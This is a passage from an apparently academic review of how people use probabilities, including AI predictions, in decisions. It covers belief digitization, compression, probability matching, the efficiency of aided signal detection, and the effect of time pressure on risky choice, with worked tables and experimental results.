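*Predictions from Uncertain Beliefs* (2015), an earlier paper by the same team, describes some of these experiments in detail. In one, participants read about a lake that had lost its sculpin fish and its crayfish. Juga snails could have caused both losses, or scuta snails could have killed the fish and aspera snails the crayfish. Most people prefer the simpler explanation, with one kind of snail. Participants also learned whether bacteria "occasionally" or "usually" spread in a lake under each explanation, and then estimated the probability that this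 lake had the bacteria.

People who allow for both explanations should give a higher estimate when bacteria are common under either one, whereas people who treat the likelier explanation as certain should respond only to how common bacteria are under that one. Johnson and colleagues recruited about 120 people for each of four versions, which differed in what participants knew about the probabilities. The last two versions compared only two kinds of snail, juga and scuta. The table gives the average estimates in per cent.

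| What participants did or knew | Bacteria uncommon under both explanations | Common only under the likelier one | Common only under the less likely one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the better explanation | 50.7 | 71.7 | 48.5 |
| Rated the probability of each (on average 66% and 34%) | 60.2 | 70.6 | 59.3 |
| Knew that the probabilities were 65% and 35% | 66.0 | 71.5 | 60.7 |
| Knew this, and that "occasionally" meant 20% and "usually" 80% | 34.3 | 64.8 | 48.0 |

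In the first three versions, the estimates were no higher when bacteria were common under the less likely explanation. Even people who had just given that explanation a one-in-three chance made predictions as if it were impossible.

The third version is weaker evidence than the first. In the third, even the likelier explanation moved the estimates by only 5.5 points, so someone who gave both explanations their proper weight would have changed their estimate by only about 3 points in response to the less likely one. In the first, the likelier explanation moved the estimates by 21 points, so the less likely one should have moved them by about 11 if those participants judged the odds as the second group did.

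When participants had all the numbers, they did take the less likely explanation into account. The correct answers in the last version are 20%, 59% and 41%, so making bacteria common under the less likely explanation should have raised the estimate by 21 points, but it rose by about 14. People can evidently use a 35% possibility, at least when the problem looks like a calculation. A doctor who has an AI's probability but no figures for how harmful each of the two errors would be is more like the third group.

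Asking people how likely something is will not reveal this habit. In *Cognition as Sense-Making*, Johnson (2017) stresses that digitization concerns how people use probabilities in further reasoning, since they can obviously understand and repeat a 70% chance of rain. He also suggests that the habit might be useful because it leaves fewer possibilities to consider. Ten uncertain events with two possible outcomes each have 1,024 combinations, but following only the most likely outcome at each step leaves one. This saves a lot of effort in a long chain of events, but very little when someone has a single probability and two possible actions.

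### Ignoring a stated 30% chance

*Belief Digitization in Economic Prediction* (Johnson and Hill, 2017) tested whether people make the same mistake about asset prices. In one experiment, participants read that analysts gave a 70% chance that a foreign government would increase public spending and a 30% chance that it would decrease spending. They also read whether the US stock market was likely to go up in each case, and then predicted the value it would have in three months.

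Participants predicted an average increase of 0.33% when a rise was unlikely whether spending increased or decreased, 3.57% when it was likely only if spending increased, and 0.37% when it was likely only if spending decreased. Giving the 30% chance its proper weight would have raised the last prediction to about 1.75%. This is some of the clearest evidence for digitization, because participants knew the probabilities and the expected effect was large enough to detect.

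One objection is that these participants may have given the single most likely value of the market instead of the average over both possibilities, in which case they were right to disregard the less likely one. Johnson and Hill reply that nearly everyone would have had to read the question this way to produce the result. The objection also doesn't apply to two of their other experiments, in which participants estimated the probability of a rise and again ignored the less likely event. However, those participants thought that event had only about a 17% chance, so ignoring it was a smaller mistake.

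Participants with more investing experience were no better at taking the less likely possibility into account, but they were members of the public, so this is weak evidence about professionals. Higher stakes might help, since Johnson and Hill mention earlier research in which people were more likely to consider several possibilities when some were threatening. A doctor may therefore consider a 30% chance of cancer even if an investor ignores a 30% chance of a spending cut.

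Dewitt, Li and colleagues (2021) found all-or-nothing reasoning in a different task. In *Categorical Belief Updating Under Uncertainty*, they told 225 people about two early-warning tests for cancer, a blood test and a scan, that gave conflicting results for a new patient. The blood test had the better record for results of this kind. Until it is known which test is right, the conflict should slightly lower one's estimate of both tests' accuracy. Most participants instead either raised their estimate for the blood test and lowered it for the scan, as if the blood test were certainly right, or changed neither estimate.

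Dewitt and colleagues suggest that both groups saw the same two options, treating the blood test as right or learning nothing, and differed only in how sure they had to be before treating the test as right. This is plausible, but some people may have changed nothing because they thought one unresolved case was too little to learn from.

### Compression and cognitive uncertainty

Other experiments have found that people treat probabilities as less extreme than they are, which is the opposite of rounding. Enke and Graeber (2023), in *Cognitive Uncertainty*, attribute this to cognitive uncertainty, which is a person's doubt about whether their decision is the best one given what they know. Someone can be sure that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads and still be unsure how much to pay for a bet on it.

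In the model, working out the best decision is a noisy mental process, so people fall back partly on a default:

average decision = λ × best decision + (1 − λ) × d

Here d is the default, the decision a person would make without thinking, and λ is a weight between 0 and 1 that falls as mental noise increases. When the task is to state a probability, the best decision is the correct probability. With λ and d both at 0.5, a person who should say 0.9 says 0.7 on average, and one who should say 0.1 says 0.3. These are the compressed numbers in the four-case table.

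Enke and Graeber asked 500 people how much various lotteries were worth to them, and another 500 to work out which of two bags a few drawn balls came from. After each answer, participants stated how certain they were that their answer lay within a narrow band around the best one. Cognitive uncertainty is 100% minus this certainty.

People with more cognitive uncertainty responded much less to the probabilities. In the lottery experiment, people with no cognitive uncertainty valued a 10% chance of $20 at an estimated average of about $5.40 and a 90% chance at about $17.10. At a cognitive uncertainty of 50%, the estimates were about $7.20 and $13.60, so raising the probability by one percentage point had only a little over half as much effect. In the experiment with the bags, increasing cognitive uncertainty from 0 to 50% reduced the effect of the correct probability on people's answers from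 0.71 to about 0.50 points per percentage point.

People who are bad at probability might also be less sure of themselves, so Enke and Graeber tested whether difficulty itself causes compression. They made some of the problems harder by writing the probabilities as arithmetic expressions. This raised cognitive uncertainty by 45% in the lottery task and 48% in the bag task, and made answers more compressed. A plain probability from an AI is easy to read, but deciding how far it should change one's mind is harder, so compression may occur at that step.

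Compression and digitization may both occur, because the tasks differ. Participants in the snail and stock-market tasks used an uncertain belief to make a further prediction, while those in the lottery and bag tasks gave a final answer. The last version of the snail experiment shows signs of both. When the chance of bacteria was 20% under either explanation, participants had no differing probabilities to combine, but their average estimate was still 34%.

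Averaging across people can also make sharp cuts look like compression. Suppose everyone in a large group uses a sharp cut, but the cuts are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The share who act then rises smoothly with the probability, although no individual's response is smooth. Similarly, Enke and Graeber note that their formula also fits people who sometimes work out an answer and sometimes choose at random. In their data, participants who were more uncertain did tend to give more variable answers to the same question. Researchers need many decisions from each person to tell compression from a cut.

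### What the explanation predicts about AI advice

The fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues is a good test of rounding because it paid the same for every correct judgement, which made 0.5 the best cutoff. Someone who rounded the AI's probability would call a statement true whenever that probability was above 0.5, and so would follow every confident prediction and do exactly as well as the AI. Participants instead overrode confident predictions too often and beat the AI where it was uncertain, and rounding predicts neither result.

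A rule with three categories does no better. If people followed the AI when its number was very high or very low and otherwise decided for themselves, they would still match the AI on its confident predictions. This would be close to the policy that gave the best results in that experiment.

Compression could explain why people override a confident AI. Someone who moves 0.95 halfway to 0.5 treats it as 0.725. Contrary evidence then needs a likelihood ratio of only about 2.6 to change their mind, when it should need 19. But the fact-checkers gave the AI's evidence a weight of about 0.8, which turns 0.95 into roughly 0.91 if true and false statements are equally common. Correcting this mild compression would have raised their accuracy very little. The radiologists' weight of 0.26 could reflect stronger compression of the AI's evidence.

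Their experiment also tests where people might put a cut. When the AI's probability was between 0.2 and 0.6, seeing it raised the radiologists' own probabilities on average. People who rounded at 0.5 would have taken most of those numbers as a sign that the abnormality was absent. A lower cut would fit the result better, for example if radiologists treated anything well above the usual rate as a warning. But double counting would produce the same increase, and a researcher who can choose the cut after seeing the results can make a coarse heuristic fit many patterns. To test the explanation, researchers must fix the cut in advance. If the explanation is right, radiologists' responses should jump at the cut but not vary within a category, so they should react the same way to 0.3 and 0.6 if both count as warnings.

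### Rounding one's own judgement instead

The explanation could still hold if people round their own judgement rather than the AI's. For example, a fact-checker might find a web page that seems to refute a statement, treat the matter as settled, and ignore the AI's estimate that the statement is 95% likely to be true. People would then override confident predictions too often, which also fits the participants' overconfidence.

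People can also be overconfident without rounding. The fact-checkers' estimated weight of 1.6 on their own evidence exaggerates it but keeps weak evidence weaker than strong evidence. Rounding and overweighting differ in how much contrary evidence a person needs before overriding the AI. Suppose again that true and false statements are equally common, and that the AI's evidence is independent of the person's.

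| How the person uses the evidence | Overrides the AI's 95% if their own evidence alone makes the opposite answer more likely than |
|---|---|
| Correctly | 95% |
| With the fact-checkers' estimated weights | 81% |
| Rounds their own judgement to certainty | 50% |

If people round probabilities into categories, we would expect a weak opinion to be as hard to change as a strong one, however confident the AI is. If they exaggerate probabilities instead, we would expect them to abandon a weak opinion when the AI is confident and keep it when the AI is unsure.

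In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) asked 377 people to look at photographs of faces and give the probability that each person was over 21. An AI then labelled the person "more likely" to be over or under 21, and participants could revise their answer. The experiment produced 60,252 pairs of answers.

People moved furthest when the AI contradicted a judgement they had been nearly sure of. Those who had put the probability that someone was over 21 at 10% or less averaged 2.5% before seeing the AI's "over 21" label and 31.8% after. The label was 2.75 times as common for people over 21 as for people under 21, so if the first answers had been calibrated and independent of the AI, Bayes' rule would have raised 2.5% only to 6.6%. People who regarded their own judgement as certain would not have moved at all.

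The result doesn't rule out rounding, though, because participants left their answer unchanged 78.6% of the time. Many of those answers already agreed with the AI, but an average of 31.8% could still combine a majority who didn't move with a minority who switched from nearly 0% to nearly 100%, which would be all-or-nothing reasoning. The spread of individual revisions would show whether this happened. The AI also gave its advice as a category, so participants couldn't respond to how confident it was.

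A better test would ask people for their own probability, show them a calibrated probability from an AI, and then have them make a decision with known consequences. Each person would face many cases, so that opinions they held equally strongly were paired with both confident and uncertain AI predictions. Someone who rounds their own judgement would stick to it regardless of the AI's probability or the consequences, while someone who only exaggerates it would switch at a point that depended on both. Asking for a probability may itself discourage rounding, so a second group should make the decisions without stating one.

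The radiology experiment has some of the necessary data, because some radiologists judged the same patients with and without the AI. But unless the researchers separately measured how much a radiologist's readings ordinarily vary, that variation would look like a response to the AI.

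## Inconsistent use of the same probability

A doctor sees two patients with the same symptoms and history, and an AI gives each a 30% chance of pneumonia. The doctor treats one and sends the other home. This is inconsistent use, and it can happen even when the doctor has read the number correctly and knows the right threshold for treatment.

People use the same probability inconsistently in at least three ways. They may make random slips in applying a rule they otherwise follow, as when a tired clerk presses the wrong key. They may apply several rules correctly but switch between them for no relevant reason. They may also match probabilities, acting on 70% of the cases rated 70% and 30% of the cases rated 30%, when they should use the rating to decide whether to act on all such cases or none.

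The table shows how often each kind of person acts in the four-case example, where a false alarm has a loss of 1, a miss has a loss of 4 and the action threshold is 0.2. The person who slips breaks the best rule at random 20% of the time. The person who switches uses a threshold of 0.2 on half the cases and 0.5 on the other half.

| AI's probability | Best rule | Slips 20% of the time | Switches between two cutoffs | Matches probabilities |
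|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 20% | 0% | 10% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 80% | 50% | 30% |
| 0.6 | 100% | 80% | 100% | 60% |
| 0.9 | 100% | 80% | 100% | 90% |
| Average loss | 0.40 | 0.725 | 0.4625 | 0.7875 |

### The cost of inconsistency

Making the wrong choice adds 0.5, 0.5, 2.0 or 3.5 to the expected loss, depending on the probability, for an average of 1.625. Someone who makes the wrong choice 20% of the time therefore adds 0.325 to their expected loss. Ignoring the AI and always acting gives an expected loss of 0.525, and the AI's probabilities can reduce that by at most 0.125, so this person would be better off without them. An error rate of 0.125/1.625, or about one in thirteen, is enough to cancel the benefit.

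This calculation assumes that slips are equally likely at every probability. People probably slip more when the two options are close, and those slips lose little. Someone who gets a quarter of the 0.1 and 0.3 cases wrong, but none of the others, slips one time in eight overall and still loses only 0.4625.

Matching leads to large losses because it produces errors even when the probability is far from the threshold. At a probability p, the matcher acts with probability p whether or not the event occurs, so false alarms and misses each occur with probability p(1 − p), and the expected loss is 5p(1 − p). More than half of the matcher's extra loss comes from the 0.6 cases, where they fail to act 40% of the time.

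The loss from switching between the two rules is the average of their separate losses, here 0.40 and 0.525. Switching can therefore never beat always using the better rule, but it does beat always using the worse one. A person who always applies a cutoff of 0.5 would do better by switching between the two rules, so a measure of consistency alone can't show how well somebody decides.

### Why the same case has to come up twice

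Suppose a doctor treats 70% of the patients rated 70% likely to have a condition. This looks like probability matching, in which the doctor picks that share at random and is wrong on 42% of the patients. But a doctor with perfect private information would also treat 70%, without any errors, because 70% of the patients have the condition and the doctor would treat exactly those.

Averaging across people can create a false appearance of probability matching, as it can with compression. If 70% of doctors always treat when the probability is 70% and the other 30% never do, the group appears to match even though each doctor is consistent.

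Researchers can separate these possibilities by giving the same person the same case twice, with the same AI prediction and the same other evidence. The informed doctor makes the same choice both times, while a matcher who chooses independently each time makes different choices on 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of the pairs.

Repeating cases at several probabilities also distinguishes the forms of inconsistency. The person in the table who slips 20% of the time contradicts themselves on 32% of pairs at every probability. The matcher does so on 18% of pairs at 0.1 and 0.9, 42% at 0.3 and 48% at 0.6. If the person who switches cutoffs picks one at random for each case, they contradict themselves on half of the pairs at 0.3 and none at the other probabilities, because the two cutoffs lead to different decisions only at 0.3.

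Showing people the same case twice can give a misleading measure of their consistency. People who remember their first answer may repeat it and look more consistent than they are. Others may have learned something in between that gives them a good reason to change. Someone who switches rules from one day to the next will look consistent if all the repeats fall on the same day. Researchers can hide the repeated cases among many others and spread them over several sessions, but few experiments with AI predictions include such repeats. Even the radiologists who saw every patient four times had different information each time.

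### Is probability matching a mistake?

Psychologists have studied matching since the early 1950s with a game in which participants earn money for guessing whether a green or a red light will come on. The order is random, but the light is green 70% of the time. Someone who always guesses green is right 70% of the time, while someone who guesses green on 70% of the rounds is right only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). Many people still do roughly the latter. Others guess green more than 70% of the time but not always, which *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy* calls over-matching. *Explaining Human Choice Probabilities with Simple Vector Representations* (2025) points out that people who match have evidently learned the probabilities. Their mistake, if it is one, comes when they turn a probability into a choice.

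One defence of matching is that people are looking for a pattern. If the lights followed a pattern, a player who found it would be right every time and would guess green on exactly 70% of the rounds. Koehler and James (2009), in *Probability matching in choice under uncertainty*, tested this defence with 120 students, who guessed the colours of 20 marbles from a bag for 50 cents per correct guess. Some students had seen 40 earlier draws one at a time, while others had learned only that 30 were green and 10 were red. Some then guessed marble by marble, while others stated how many of their 20 guesses would be green. Students who had seen no sequence and gave only a total had no way to find or use a pattern.

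Matching was just as common among those students. Across all the groups, 46 people guessed green in exact proportion to their own estimate of the share of green marbles, and only 14 always guessed the more common colour. Afterwards, the experimenters described both strategies and asked which would earn more. Of the 46 exact matchers, 18 chose always guessing the more common colour, while only one of the 14 who had done that chose matching. This suggests that many people match because they don't think of the better strategy.

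The same psychologists review the wider evidence in *Probability Matching, Fast and Slow* (Koehler and James, 2014). They propose that a 70% chance makes people expect seven greens in ten rounds, so they guess green seven times. In one of their experiments, people played either one game ten times or ten different games, all with 70% and 30% chances. Only 3% of those who played different games matched these chances exactly, compared with 38% of those who repeated one game. If this carries over to work with an AI, matching should be rarer among doctors, whose patients visibly differ, than among people who sort hundreds of similar images.

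There is also evidence for the pattern-search account. Koehler and James describe an experiment by Gaissmaier and Schooler in which people who had matched on a random sequence were better at spotting a real pattern later. Making a sequence look more random reduces matching. In one study, a distracting second task also reduced it, which would be surprising if matching were the effortless response, but another study found no such effect. Koehler and James reply that matching may be easy to think of but laborious to carry out, because the player has to keep track of past guesses. They also point out that a player can look for patterns while always guessing green, because the game shows the outcome whichever color the player guesses.

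The reply is weaker when people see the outcome only if they act. A bank that refuses a payment may never learn whether it was legitimate, so approving a few doubtful payments could be a sensible way to check the AI. *Exploration and recency as the main proximate causes of probability matching* attributes matching mainly to this kind of exploration and to the influence of recent outcomes. But both explanations apply to people learning the probabilities from experience, and people also match when the experimenter tells them the probabilities.

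Competition can also justify matching. If 70% of the food is in one place and animals share whatever they find, each gets the same amount when 70% of them go there, and none gains by moving. *Competitive Search with a Faulty Satnav (GPS)* (2026) analyses a search game in which following a navigation device as often as it is right is an equilibrium, meaning that no player can do better by changing strategy alone. A doctor deciding whether to treat has no such competitors, so matching is a mistake when the probability is calibrated, the harm from each kind of error is fixed and there is nothing to learn from the outcome.

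It is less clear how often people who appear to match probabilities really do. In *Evidence gathering under competitive and noncompetitive rewards* (2024), people made forecasts from a set of red and green cards, some of them hidden. Their average choices lay between matching and the best strategy. This pattern was consistent with a model in which people choose partly at random but err less often when an error costs more. The estimated randomness hardly changed when the experimenters changed how they paid people or gave them feedback.

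The fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues provides a rough test of probability matching with a calibrated AI. People who chose each answer as often as the AI's probability implied would have been right about 69% of the time when that probability was 0.81 and 64% of the time when it was 0.24. The actual figures were 79% and 73%, so matching can't describe what most of them did. Slips are harder to rule out, because at 0.24 a person who followed the answer the AI rated more likely, but slipped on about one statement in seventeen, would also have scored 73%.

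### Measuring sensitivity

The most detailed evidence on inconsistent use comes from detection tasks, in which people decide whether something is present and an automated aid gives its own answer. Researchers usually measure performance in these tasks by sensitivity, or d′ (pronounced "d prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of positive cases a person calls positive, and the false-alarm rate is the share of negative cases they call positive. The function z converts each rate into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations, and d′ is z of the hit rate minus z of the false-alarm rate. A person who guesses has a d′ of 0. Someone with 84% hits and 16% false alarms has a d′ of about 2, and someone with 93% hits and 7% false alarms has about 3.

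Unlike plain accuracy, d′ separates the ability to tell the cases apart from a general leaning towards one answer. In the standard model, someone working alone who consistently demands too much evidence before saying "yes" has fewer hits but also fewer false alarms, so their d′ stays the same. Random slips do lower d′, which falls from 2 to about 1.1 if someone accidentally gives the opposite answer 20% of the time.

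### Seven ways to use a 93% reliable aid

In *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, Bartlett and McCarley (2017) asked people to judge whether images of blue and orange dots were mostly blue or mostly orange. Each dot had a 52% chance of being the correct colour. Participants judged 100 images alone and 100 after seeing an aid's answer, and they learned after each image whether they had been right. The experimenters told them the aid was correct 93% of the time, which corresponds to a d′ of 3.

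Bartlett and McCarley compared the participants with seven models of how a person might combine the two judgements. The third column below gives the d′ each model predicts for a hypothetical person whose d′ is 2 when working alone. The last column gives the average gap between each model's prediction and participants' actual d′ across three experiments with 113 people in total.

| Model | What the person does | d′ for someone who scores 2 alone | Predicted minus actual d′ |
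|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal weighting | Weighs the strength of both kinds of evidence by their reliability | 3.6 | 1.00 |
| Uniform weighting | Gives both kinds of evidence equal weight | 3.5 | 0.92 |
| Optimal contingent criterion | Needs less evidence for the aid's answer than against it, by the right amount | 3.3 | 0.69 |
| No/no | Says "orange" if either of them does | 3.1 | 0.46 |
| Best decides | Leaves every decision to the better of the two | 3.0 | 0.29 |
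| Probability matching | Defers to the aid 93% of the time | 2.9 | 0.11 |
| Coin flip | Tosses a coin when they disagree | 2.4 | −0.27 |

The aid raised participants' d′ by 0.54 on average, but they would have done better by always copying it. They were correct about 90% of the time in the first experiment.

In two of the experiments, the aid also showed how strong its evidence was, with messages such as "Orange 2.14". If both colours are equally common, a strength of 0.2 means that the aid has about a 65% chance of being right, and 2.14 means over 99%. But participants gained no more from the aid than in the experiment where it named only a colour. They were told only that higher numbers meant more reliable, but *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* (Bartlett, 2018) found that people still used the aid very inefficiently when it gave confidence ratings, likelihood ratios or verbal descriptions.

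The matching model came closest to participants' overall sensitivity, but the participants were probably not matching. Someone who matched would defer to the aid 93% of the time and otherwise judge for themselves, so they would agree with it on about 99% of the images. The participants favoured the aid's answer much less than that.

Bartlett and McCarley then fitted two more flexible models. In the first, people always take the aid into account but shift their cutoff too little, by an estimated half or so of the correct amount. In the second, people randomly defer to the aid on some trials and ignore it on the rest, and how often they defer varies from person to person. Only the second is inconsistent use, because in the first people under-respond steadily. The two models fitted almost equally well, scoring 2375 and 2374 on a measure where lower is better and a difference of at least 3 would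 count as considerable evidence.

The experimenters favoured the cutoff explanation, because random deference fitted the data only if people's rates of deferring were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, which seemed implausible. They suggested testing the two explanations by checking when people override the aid. Someone whose cutoff shifts too little should do so mainly when their own evidence is strong, whereas someone who defers at random should do so equally often when it is weak.

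### Evidence for switching between rules

*Identifying inefficient strategies in automation-aided signal detection* (Tikhomirov, Bartlett and colleagues, 2023) compared these explanations again in two experiments. Participants judged from numerical readings whether a signal was present, at one of two levels of difficulty. The researchers added a third model, in which people choose at random on each trial between shifting their cutoff and deferring to the aid, and it fitted best.

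That is the most direct evidence of rule switching in this line of work, though a mixture of rules can imitate either rule alone and so has more ways to fit the data. Response times also suggest switching. In *Do people use all information when making decisions with an automated aid?* (Kneeland and Houpt, 2021), people made quick judgements of length with an imperfect aid. The timing of their answers suggested that they used only one source of information on each trial, but both the aid and the lengths influenced their answers over the whole session, so they may have been alternating between the two.

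Alternating between the aid and one's own eyes can be consistent. Someone who consults the aid only when they can't tell which length is greater has a relevant reason to switch, but their choices would look random to an experimenter who doesn't know how clear each comparison was to them. Repeated identical trials would help here too, by showing whether a person given the same lengths and the same advice sometimes relies on the aid and sometimes on their own eyes.

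People use aids poorly when judging X-rays and faces, as they do with dots and numbers. In *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (2021), people searched X-ray images of bags for knives with a 93% reliable aid, and their performance was closest to that of someone who deferred to it half the time. *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed five experiments on matching faces and again found performance closest to the least efficient models. These results establish that people fail to use much of an aid's information, but not that inconsistency is the cause, because consistently giving the aid too little weight can lower sensitivity as much as deferring to it at random.

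### Better aids and less efficient use

Efficiency is a measure of how much of the available information a person uses. In acoustics, ASA Standards' *efficiency (of a detector)* defines it as the signal-to-noise energy ratio that an ideal detector needs divided by the ratio that the actual detector needs to perform equally well. Where the square of the ideal detector's d′ is proportional to that energy ratio, this works out as

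efficiency = (actual d′ / best possible d′)².

The illustrative person in the table can reach a d′ of at most about 3.3 with an aid that names only a colour. If they ignore the aid, their d′ stays at 2 and their efficiency is 37%. If they toss a coin whenever they and the aid disagree, their efficiency is about 55%.

*Leaving money on the table* (2025) reports an experiment in which 127 people performed a detection task with and without an aid. The aid's reliability and the task's difficulty varied between participants. People fell short of the best strategy in every condition, especially when the aid was most reliable and when the task was most difficult. *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2020) had earlier reported nearly optimal use of an aid that was right 60% of the time and very inefficient use of one that was right 96% of the time.

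*Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, a supplement to the 2025 study, explains how to calculate the best possible d′. After each answer from the aid, the ideal user works out the probability that a signal is present and shifts their cutoff to match, moving it further when the aid is more reliable. The calculation then averages the resulting hits and false alarms over trials where the aid is right and trials where it is wrong.

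Applying this method to a person who always ignores the aid shows why efficiency can fall even if people's behaviour stays the same. If the person's d′ is 2, they are 96% efficient with a 60% reliable aid, because they had little to gain from it, but only 30% efficient with a 96% reliable one. Efficiency also falls when the task is harder. With a 93% reliable aid, it falls from 37% to 11% if the person's own d′ drops from 2 to 1. People in these experiments did not ignore good aids completely, but the pattern suggests that they failed to rely on aids more when they had more reason to. Someone who consistently gave every aid the same modest weight would make the same mistake.

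People can use an aid inefficiently in this sense and still benefit greatly from it. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025) compares people's aided performance with their own unaided performance instead of with an ideal user's. By that standard, aids improved efficiency more on difficult tasks in one experiment, though this difference was less apparent in a second experiment that mixed different kinds of aid.

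### When noise looks like under-response

If a person's reports of a 50% chance are too high as often as they are too low, the errors can cancel out on average. Near the ends of the scale they usually can't, because a person who should say 95% has far more room to err downwards than upwards. Suppose somebody gives the correct probability 80% of the time and otherwise picks a number at random between 0 and 100%. Their average answer is 82% when the correct answer is 90%, and 18% when it is 10%. Random error alone makes them appear to compress probabilities towards the middle.

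Researchers can distinguish people who consistently under-respond to evidence from people who sometimes guess by asking the same question repeatedly. Someone who consistently under-responds says about 82% each time, while someone who sometimes guesses usually says 90% and occasionally gives a very different answer. Those guesses pull the average down but leave the median at 90%, so researchers can compare the two. They can also include a separate rate of random guessing in their statistical model, so that guesses don't count as a weak response to the evidence.

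When researchers use one report to predict a later one, random errors also make people seem to give their first opinion too little weight. As with the radiologists' repeated readings, an unusually high first report tends to be followed by a lower one even if the person's opinion hasn't changed. If opinions vary across cases with a variance of 3 in log odds, and the random errors in each report have a variance of 1, the estimated weight will be 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75, even though the true weight is 1.

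The standard correction requires at least two reports of the same case under the same conditions. If the errors are independent and equally large, the correlation between the two reports is also 0.75, and dividing the estimated weight by that correlation restores the correct value of 1. Researchers can also use one report to predict the other and then relate the final judgement to that prediction, which removes the error the two reports don't share. Both methods correct too little if people remember their first answer and repeat its error.

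When an analysis includes two correlated sources of evidence, noise in the measure of one can also inflate the estimated weight on the other. A noisy measure of a radiologist's own opinion misses part of that opinion, and the analysis will credit some of the missing part's effect to the AI's prediction, because both are based on the same X-ray. This noise could explain why the radiologists' weight on their own evidence was slightly low, but it would tend to make their weight on the AI's evidence look too high, so it is a poor explanation for a weight of only 0.26.

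## What time limits do to choices that involve probabilities

People in a hurry may act on a probability less consistently, or they may replace it with a cruder rule. Most experiments that could distinguish these two effects use gambles, in which the experimenter states the correct chance of each prize. Participants are therefore acting on calibrated probabilities, though no AI is involved and they usually have no private information.

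### Trading effort against accuracy

*Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making* (Payne, Bettman and Johnson, 1986) is an influential account of how people adapt to time pressure. It starts from the finding that the same person makes decisions differently on different occasions. Sometimes people use a compensatory strategy, in which an option's good features can make up for its bad ones. At other times they use a noncompensatory strategy, such as picking the option that is best on the most important feature and ignoring the rest. On the effort–accuracy view, people choose a strategy by weighing the effort it requires against its chance of finding the best option.

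Payne and colleagues measure effort by counting the elementary steps in each strategy, such as reading a number or comparing two numbers. Suppose a doctor is choosing between two treatments, each with four features that differ in importance. Weighing all the features takes about 31 steps: reading eight scores and their eight weights, multiplying each score by its weight, making six additions and comparing the two totals. Using only the most important feature takes about 10: reading four weights, finding the largest with three comparisons, reading two scores and comparing them.

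With time for only 20 steps, the doctor who weighs everything evaluates one treatment and a third of the other, while the doctor who uses one feature finishes. A simple rule can therefore beat a thorough one when time is short. In computer simulations of ten strategies, Payne and colleagues found that several shortcuts were clearly more accurate than weighing everything under time limits.

No shortcut worked well in every situation. In an earlier simulation by Johnson and Payne, treating all outcomes as equally likely worked well when their probabilities were similar. When the probabilities varied more, the most accurate shortcut was to look only at each gamble's most likely outcome. That rule resembles belief digitization, which may therefore be a sensible shortcut when one possibility is much more likely than the rest.

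Someone short of time can work faster, skip the less important information or change strategy. Payne and colleagues recorded which information people looked at and found that people adapted to time limits much as the simulation suggested they should.

People don't always adapt well to time pressure, though. *When time is money* reports two experiments in which delay reduced what participants could earn. Under this pressure, participants had a lower expected payoff when their goal was to choose accurately than when it was to save effort.

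A person in a hurry may keep the same strategy and make more mistakes instead of switching to a heuristic. The effort–accuracy view is consistent with either response.

### Three reasons for the same change

Time pressure can change how often people choose the riskier of two gambles without changing their attitude to risk. *Distinguishing three effects of time pressure on risk taking* (Olschewski and Rieskamp, 2021) gives a hypothetical example in which people choose the riskier gamble 40% of the time when they have plenty of time and 45% of the time when they are in a hurry. They might have become less averse to risk, but more random error would produce the same change, because it pushes choices towards 50%. A switch to a simpler strategy could also produce it.

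Their model of choice has two parts:

value of a gamble = average payoff + β × spread of payoffs

probability of choosing the riskier gamble = Φ(its value minus the other's value, divided by θ)

The average payoff is the expected value, and the spread is the standard deviation. The number β is the person's attitude to risk and is negative if they dislike risk. The function Φ comes from the bell curve and turns 0 into 50%, 1 into 84% and −1 into 16%. The last number, θ, is called the consistency parameter, but a larger θ means noisier choices.

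An invented case shows how the three explanations differ. A person faces many pairs of gambles and chooses the riskier one 40% of the time when the average payoffs are equal. Time pressure might halve their dislike of risk, double θ, or lead them to choose by the largest prize alone in one choice out of twelve. In the table, the riskier gamble always has the largest prize.

| Average payoff of the riskier gamble | Plenty of time | Dislike of risk halves | Noise doubles | Largest prize decides one choice in twelve |
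|---|---|---|---|---|
| Much worse | 16% | 19% | 31% | 23% |
| The same | 40% | 45% | 45% | 45% |
| Much better | 84% | 87% | 69% | 85% |

All three changes raise the middle figure to 45%, so researchers could not tell them apart using only such pairs. When the riskier gamble is much better, extra noise makes people choose it less often, while the other two changes make them choose it slightly more often. Distinguishing a new preference from a new strategy is harder and requires many choices per person or specially designed gambles.

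For a doctor who acts on probabilities, a change in β is like a change in the probability at which the doctor acts, whereas a rise in θ is like more random errors around an unchanged threshold.

### Thirty seconds or two

In their first experiment, Olschewski and Rieskamp asked 43 current and former students to choose between gambles drawn as pie charts. Each person saw the same 120 pairs twice, once with a limit of 30 seconds per choice and once with a limit of 2 seconds. The experimenters paid out one randomly drawn choice, and a participant who had missed the deadline on that choice got no bonus. The median choice took 3.6 seconds under the 30-second limit, which therefore put people under almost no pressure, and 1.8 seconds under the 2-second limit.

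Participants chose the riskier gamble 36% of the time with the long limit and 40% with the short one. In the model, noise explains this increase. The estimate of θ rose from 0.15 to 0.32, and nearly everyone became less consistent. There was no systematic change in β, as some people became a little more averse to risk and others a little less.

Olschewski and Rieskamp added three noncompensatory rules to the model to look for changes of strategy. Someone using one of these rules compares a single outcome of each gamble, such as the worst, and moves on to another outcome only if the difference is too small to matter. The estimated share of people using such a rule rose from 4% to 23% under time pressure. Olschewski and Rieskamp call this increase slight, which seems an understatement, but over three quarters of participants still appeared to weigh payoffs against risk. Most of those who used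 a simple rule seemed to compare the worst outcomes first, which usually favours the safer gamble. Switching to simple rules would therefore tend to reduce risky choices, so it doesn't explain well why they increased.

The second experiment gave 60 psychology students more complicated gambles, some with four possible outcomes. Each student's time limit was set so that a quarter of their own practice choices had been faster. These limits averaged 4.1 seconds and were again compared with 30 seconds. Under the shorter limits, risky choices rose from 34% to 38% and θ rose from 0.26 to 0.36, while attitudes to risk again did not change systematically. The estimated share of people using simple rules rose from 21% to 38%, but this time the data were also compatible with no increase.

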